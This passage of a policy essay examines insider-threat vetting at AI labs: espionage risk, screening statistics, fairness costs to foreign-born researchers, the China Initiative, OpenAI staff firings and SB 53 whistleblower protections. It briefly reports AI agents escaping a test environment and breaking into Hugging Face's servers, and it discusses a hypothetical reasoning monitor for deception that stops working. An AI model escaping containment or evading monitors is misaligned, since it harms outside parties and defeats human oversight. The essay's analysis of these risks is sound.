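Other evidence makes the premise likely anyway. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). These witnesses may know of classified cases, which gives their opinion some weight but makes it hard for others to check. States have also allegedly recruited technology workers before. The Justice Department accused two Twitter employees of taking cash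 and gifts, including a luxury watch, to give Saudi Arabia private information about users, some of whom had criticized the Saudi royal family. A government willing to recruit employees to get email addresses would presumably do the same to get a frontier model.

Public cases are also a biased sample because they include only people who were caught. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganized thief can go unnoticed for 18 months, a trained agent could probably last longer. The lack of a proven state agent at a lab is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

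Outsiders can also steal from AI labs, so the claim that insiders can take what outsiders cannot is too strong. Most of the attack vectors on RAND's list fall outside human intelligence, and hackers can steal files without help from staff. A hacker may need only one stolen password to open a document that 160,000 accounts can access. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

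Insiders can get some things more easily than outsiders can, and some secrets are never stored in a file. A recorder in a conference room can pick up plans that executives might not write down, but someone has to get into the building to plant it. Insiders also become more valuable to a state as a lab's defenses against hackers improve, so a lab that spends heavily on computer security has more reason to worry about its staff.

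### How many hostile insiders to expect

Two cases are too few to show how often vetting works. Intelligence agencies may not have a good estimate of how many hostile people work at the labs, and nobody else does. The two examples below use invented numbers to show what affects how often vetting works.

In the first example, each employee independently has the same small chance, *p*, of being hostile. The chance that all *n* employees are harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one hostile insider is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 percent and screening removes 80 percent of hostile people, *p* falls to 0.02 percent.

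| People with access | Without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.0% |

Screening all 1,000 people greatly reduces the risk, but limiting access to 50 people reduces it more, even without screening. Doing both lowers the risk to about 1 percent.

However, *p* would not stay the same. If a foreign service learned that only 50 people could reach the weights, it would concentrate on them. If its efforts raised each one's chance of being hostile to 0.4 percent, the risk without screening would be back to 18 percent, the same as for 1,000 screened employees. At 1 percent each, the risk would be 39 percent without screening and 9.5 percent with it. Restricting access therefore makes it more important to vet the people who keep it and to protect them from bribery and threats.

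Assuming 80 percent is also generous for a hiring check, because it cannot catch people who turn hostile later. If half of the hostile insiders turned only after joining, a hiring check that caught 80 percent of the rest would remove 40 percent overall. The risk among 1,000 people would then be 45 percent instead of 18.

The second example, about false alarms, is a lab with 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies. The lab uses a check that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the check catches 1.6 spies and flags about 100 innocent people, so only about one in 63 of the people it flags is a spy. If the check's errors are independent, there is also a 36 percent chance that it misses at least one spy.

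Spies are so rare that most flagged employees would be innocent unless the check wrongly flagged no more than about 0.08 percent of innocent people, or one in 1,250. No interview or database search is likely to be that precise when the warning signs include relatives abroad, foreign travel and job offers. Employees with foreign ties would probably receive most of the false alarms.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the lab responds to a flag. A security team could follow up 100 flags with private conversations and a closer look at access logs, but if the lab dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 60 innocent employees for every spy it removed. Applying the same check only to the 50 people who can access the model weights would produce two or three false alarms, few enough to investigate properly.

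## The costs to talent, fairness and openness

Vetting is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Some of its drawbacks are easy to see, such as investigators' salaries and the weeks new hires wait for access. Critics worry more about researchers who take jobs elsewhere, employees who are suspected because of their relatives, and staff who stop raising concerns.

### How much US AI research depends on people from abroad

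About 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Just Security, which cites figures from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This group is much broader than the "foreign persons" defined in export law, because it includes naturalized citizens, green-card holders and Americans who studied abroad. The figure also covers leading researchers across the field, not specifically those at the labs, which do not publish their employees' nationalities.

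Among authors at top AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024, 38 percent had done their undergraduate studies in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, according to figures that Just Security takes from the Global AI Talent Tracker of the think tank MacroPolo. The exact share is uncertain, because MacroPolo's edition on NeurIPS 2022 gave 38 percent for a narrower group, top researchers working at US institutions.

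Many Chinese researchers who train in the United States stay. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon 2026) cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. Among earlier graduates, between 85 and 95 percent were still there after at least five years.

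These numbers show how much the United States could lose if foreign researchers left, but nobody seems to have a good measurement of how many would leave because of vetting. A long questionnaire and an interview probably drive away far fewer people than a ban on doing the work.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department came close to imposing such a ban on June 12, 2026, when it required a license for two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign staff's access to the models, whether or not they had passed a background check.

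Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, so it could still impose similar controls on any lab's next model. Officials had already floated a wider ban on foreign employees' access to frontier models at US labs. The Information reported, according to Just Security, that industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order that June.

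The controls lasted 18 days, which was too short to show whether researchers would leave, and Anthropic has not published a count of resignations or delayed projects. But an engineer on a work visa who is choosing between San Francisco and London now has a reason to hesitate, because she could suddenly lose access to her own project even if her record is clean.

### The case for exclusion, and the reply

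The best argument for excluding some foreign nationals is that vetting is least effective where the risk is greatest. A US investigator cannot inspect police files in Beijing or interview an applicant's former neighbors there. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can pressure relatives who still live there. An honest employee with a perfect record could therefore be coerced into stealing. A lab can also recover more easily from turning away a researcher than from the theft of a model, which it cannot recall. The US government applies some of this reasoning to its own secrets by granting clearances only to citizens.

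Donovan, a former White House official for research security, opposes broad exclusion, but a remark in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) strengthens the argument. He reports a former CIA colleague's view that trained intelligence officers struggle to infiltrate universities because they lack the technical knowledge. If the same is true of AI labs, a state would do better to pressure a genuine researcher than to train an impostor.

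Opponents of exclusion reply that the people a country shuts out keep working elsewhere. In the 1950s the United States detained and then deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on suspicion of Communist sympathies. Qian went on to build China's ballistic missile and space programs. An AI researcher forced out of a lab would likewise take the training methods they remembered, and China runs programs to recruit such people. Simon adds that restrictions push China to improve its own universities and laboratories faster.

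Qian's story is only one case, and China might well have built missiles without him. Not everyone who leaves the United States goes to China, either. Donovan's examples of recent departures include Kai Chen, who worked on ChatGPT and moved to Canada. The United States loses some talent in a move like that, without its main rival benefiting.

The effect of excluding foreign nationals depends on how many jobs the exclusion covers. Under RAND's SL3 limits, at most 50 people work with the weights directly, and a lab could keep foreign nationals out of those jobs while employing them almost everywhere else. Barring them from using frontier models at all would end much of their research. The fear of irreversible theft is a serious argument for the narrow rule but a weak one for the broad rule, because using a model through a monitored interface does not let anyone steal its weights.

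### How checks on foreign ties become checks on ancestry

A question about relatives abroad affects recent immigrants most, even if everyone has to answer it. They nearly always have something to report, while people whose families arrived a century ago usually don't. Each relative gives the investigator more to examine, and records in another language or with several spellings of a name produce more discrepancies. Managers who notice that these candidates take longer to approve may then stop hiring them, at which point a surname can count against an applicant before vetting begins.

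To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of the 2,000 employees in the earlier example have close relatives in a country of concern. If the check wrongly flags 15 percent of them but only 1.7 percent of everyone else, about 75 of the roughly 100 false alarms would fall on a quarter of the staff. An innocent person in that group would be about nine times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent colleague outside it.

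US law limits what a private lab can do about foreign ties. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race or national origin, which includes the country a person's ancestors came from. A rule that doesn't mention race or national origin can also violate Title VII if it disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue. Title VII has an exception for security requirements that the government imposes under a statute or executive order, but a vetting scheme that a lab designs for itself would not ordinarily qualify.

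The Immigration and Nationality Act generally prohibits employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders in hiring or firing, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Workers on temporary visas do not have that protection, although Title VII still covers them. Employers can break these rules while trying to comply with export controls. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

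A lab is safer if it asks everyone in a given role the same questions and decides each case on its details. Questioning only the Chinese-born members of a team would expose the lab to a lawsuit and miss any spy born elsewhere.

### What the China Initiative showed

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding from US agencies. The results in five of its best-known cases varied widely:

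| Defendant | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Trying to steal aviation secrets | A jury convicted him in 2021; the sentence was 20 years |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard chemist | Lying about a Chinese recruitment program; tax offenses | A jury convicted him in 2021; he served two days in jail and six months of home confinement |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee engineer | Hiding Chinese ties from NASA | The first trial ended in a hung jury; a judge acquitted him in 2021 |
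| Gang Chen, MIT engineer | Hiding Chinese ties in a grant application | Prosecutors dropped the case in 2022 |
| Feng Tao, University of Kansas chemist | Hiding a Chinese university post | A jury convicted him on four counts in 2022; the trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court the last in 2024 |

Xu's case shows that the threat was real. It also shows that reporting and cooperation from inside a company can work, because the GE Aviation engineer he had cultivated then cooperated with the FBI. The four academics faced no espionage charges, and only Lieber's conviction survived. Lieber took a post in Shenzhen in 2025, the outcome that critics of exclusion predict.

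The department ended the program in February 2022. Matt Olsen, then the assistant attorney general for national security, said that grouping the cases by country had helped create "a harmful perception that the department applies a lower standard" to people with ties to China. He also said he had seen no sign that prejudice drove any decision, but Hu and Chen had still been arrested and prosecuted.

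Employers acted on similar suspicions without going to court. The National Institutes of Health investigated scientists for undisclosed affiliations, patents and grants, and 119 of them, almost half, lost their jobs, as Donovan reports. A lab would want to know if someone concealed a paid foreign post, and could fairly discipline them for it, but the concealment is weak evidence of theft. A lab that treats an incomplete form as proof of spying will probably repeat the Initiative's mistakes.

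### When an employee's family lives under a coercive state

The usual answer to the fairness objection is to judge people by their conduct and contacts, as Just Security recommends, rather than by their nationality. This works better for things people choose, such as a second salary, a hidden company or a post at a military university, than it does for family. The export-law screening for "substantive contacts" includes continuing contact with nationals of the listed countries, which, read literally, would cover an engineer's weekly calls to her mother in Shanghai.

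If the lab ignores the fact that an engineer's mother lives in China, it leaves the engineer exposed to a threat it knows about. If it excludes the engineer, it punishes her for where her mother lives, and it will exclude most of her colleagues who grew up in China for the same reason. It would also turn away people who fled the Chinese government and have more reason than most to resist it.

A better approach is to treat the relative as a vulnerability and help the employee manage it. The lab can tell her whom to contact if the police visit her mother, and promise that she will not lose her job for reporting it. It can also require a second person to approve every transfer of weights, so she can truthfully tell anyone who threatens her that she cannot do what they ask.

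This approach has limits. A lab in San Francisco cannot protect a woman in Shanghai, and a two-person rule does not stop the engineer from describing a training method. For the few jobs that involve moving weights or running the security controls, a lab might reasonably decide that the risk is too high. It should then tell the engineer that she has done nothing wrong, give her comparable work, and let her challenge the decision.

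### What compartmentalization does to research

Compartmentalization has a drawback even when everyone is loyal, because somebody must decide in advance what each person needs to know. Donovan retells a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about the Manhattan Project, where staff at Oak Ridge separated uranium for the atomic bomb while the physicists worked at Los Alamos. According to Feynman, the Oak Ridge staff knew too little nuclear physics to solve their production problems, and this risked a major accident. He and others persuaded the government to let them explain the physics, and production recovered. Feynman told the story many years later and it flatters him, but withholding information could plausibly cause such problems.

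Safety researchers at an AI lab can end up in the same position. Suppose one team watches a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, while another team adopts a secret training method that makes the reasoning less informative. If the monitoring team is not allowed to know about the method, it may keep trusting a monitor that no longer works. The lab can prevent this by including safety staff in the compartment. A few more people would then know the secret, which seems a small drawback.

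Secrecy also costs money. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, estimated that security measures could roughly double the cost of a university research program with a budget of $1 million to $3 million a year. Much of the increase would pay for secure buildings and compliance staff. A lab that spends billions on computing would hardly notice these expenses, and delays would probably hurt it more.

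Some limits on publication protect real secrets, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check a lab's claims about safety. Miles Brundage, who led a team at OpenAI that studied how to prepare for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024).

### Leak rules and the OpenAI dismissals

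A rule against sharing confidential information applies to both spies and researchers worried about safety. OpenAI has twice dismissed staff in disputes where the company and the dismissed staff disagree about whether the rule was used to protect confidential information or to suppress safety concerns.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation. OpenAI fired both of them, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. News of the firings broke on October 1.

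OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI has not published the details.

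*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) contains the most specific accounts, which come from the researchers themselves. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three denied leaking to The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model.

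Outsiders have not seen the evidence, so they cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have found serious violations that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets. But if Korbak's and Wang's accounts are accurate, better procedures could have prevented at least part of the dispute. A written agreement could have specified what Korbak was allowed to tell METR, and the IT department could have removed Wang's access when she asked. The three wrote that the abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. Such fear also harms security, because an insider-threat program relies on employees to report problems.

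Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 is an odder case, because he had been warning that security was too weak. By his account, he wrote a memo saying that OpenAI could not protect its secrets from foreign spies, and shared it with board members. He says human resources then gave him a warning and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He also says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

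The main official reason for Aschenbrenner's firing was a leak. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI #8* (2024) that Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that the firing looks like retaliation if Aschenbrenner's statements are true. OpenAI said in July 2024 that his concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a genuine rule against sharing documents and still enforce it more strictly against a critic.

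### What whistleblower laws protect

In a June 2024 letter, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed," according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). California's SB 53, whose protections took effect on January 1, 2026, gives staff some of what the letter requested but does not cover public disclosure.

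LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee may report a violation of law to the government, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A company's failure to follow its own published safety framework counts as a violation. Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they do not have to be right.

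Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board quarterly. An employee who sues over retaliation and wins can recover attorney's fees, according to CalMatters. These rules would probably help someone in Aschenbrenner's position today. If a lab's framework promised certain protections for model weights, an employee could tell the state attorney general that the lab was breaking that promise.

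The protections have large gaps:

- Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered, although labs rely on both for safety testing.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The statute does not explicitly protect telling the public, even when danger is imminent.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a frontier lab, though a lawsuit could cost more.

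SB 53 also does not list METR among the recipients of protected reports, so what Korbak told METR would not ordinarily have been protected. He might still have a claim if he had raised the same concerns with a superior and could show that OpenAI fired him for doing so.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025 after bargaining with the industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said that companies feared losing trade secrets and that protecting too many people would invite abuse. That fear is a reasonable argument against protecting every public leak, but a much weaker one against protecting a contractor who reports a danger confidentially to the attorney general.

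*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty members of Congress had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify an anonymous internal reporter, so labs would have to provide that protection themselves. The logs that show a spy's downloads can also show who opened a particular safety report the day before a complaint arrived. A lab could forbid its insider-threat team from searching the logs to identify reporters, and have someone outside the security department check that the team complies.
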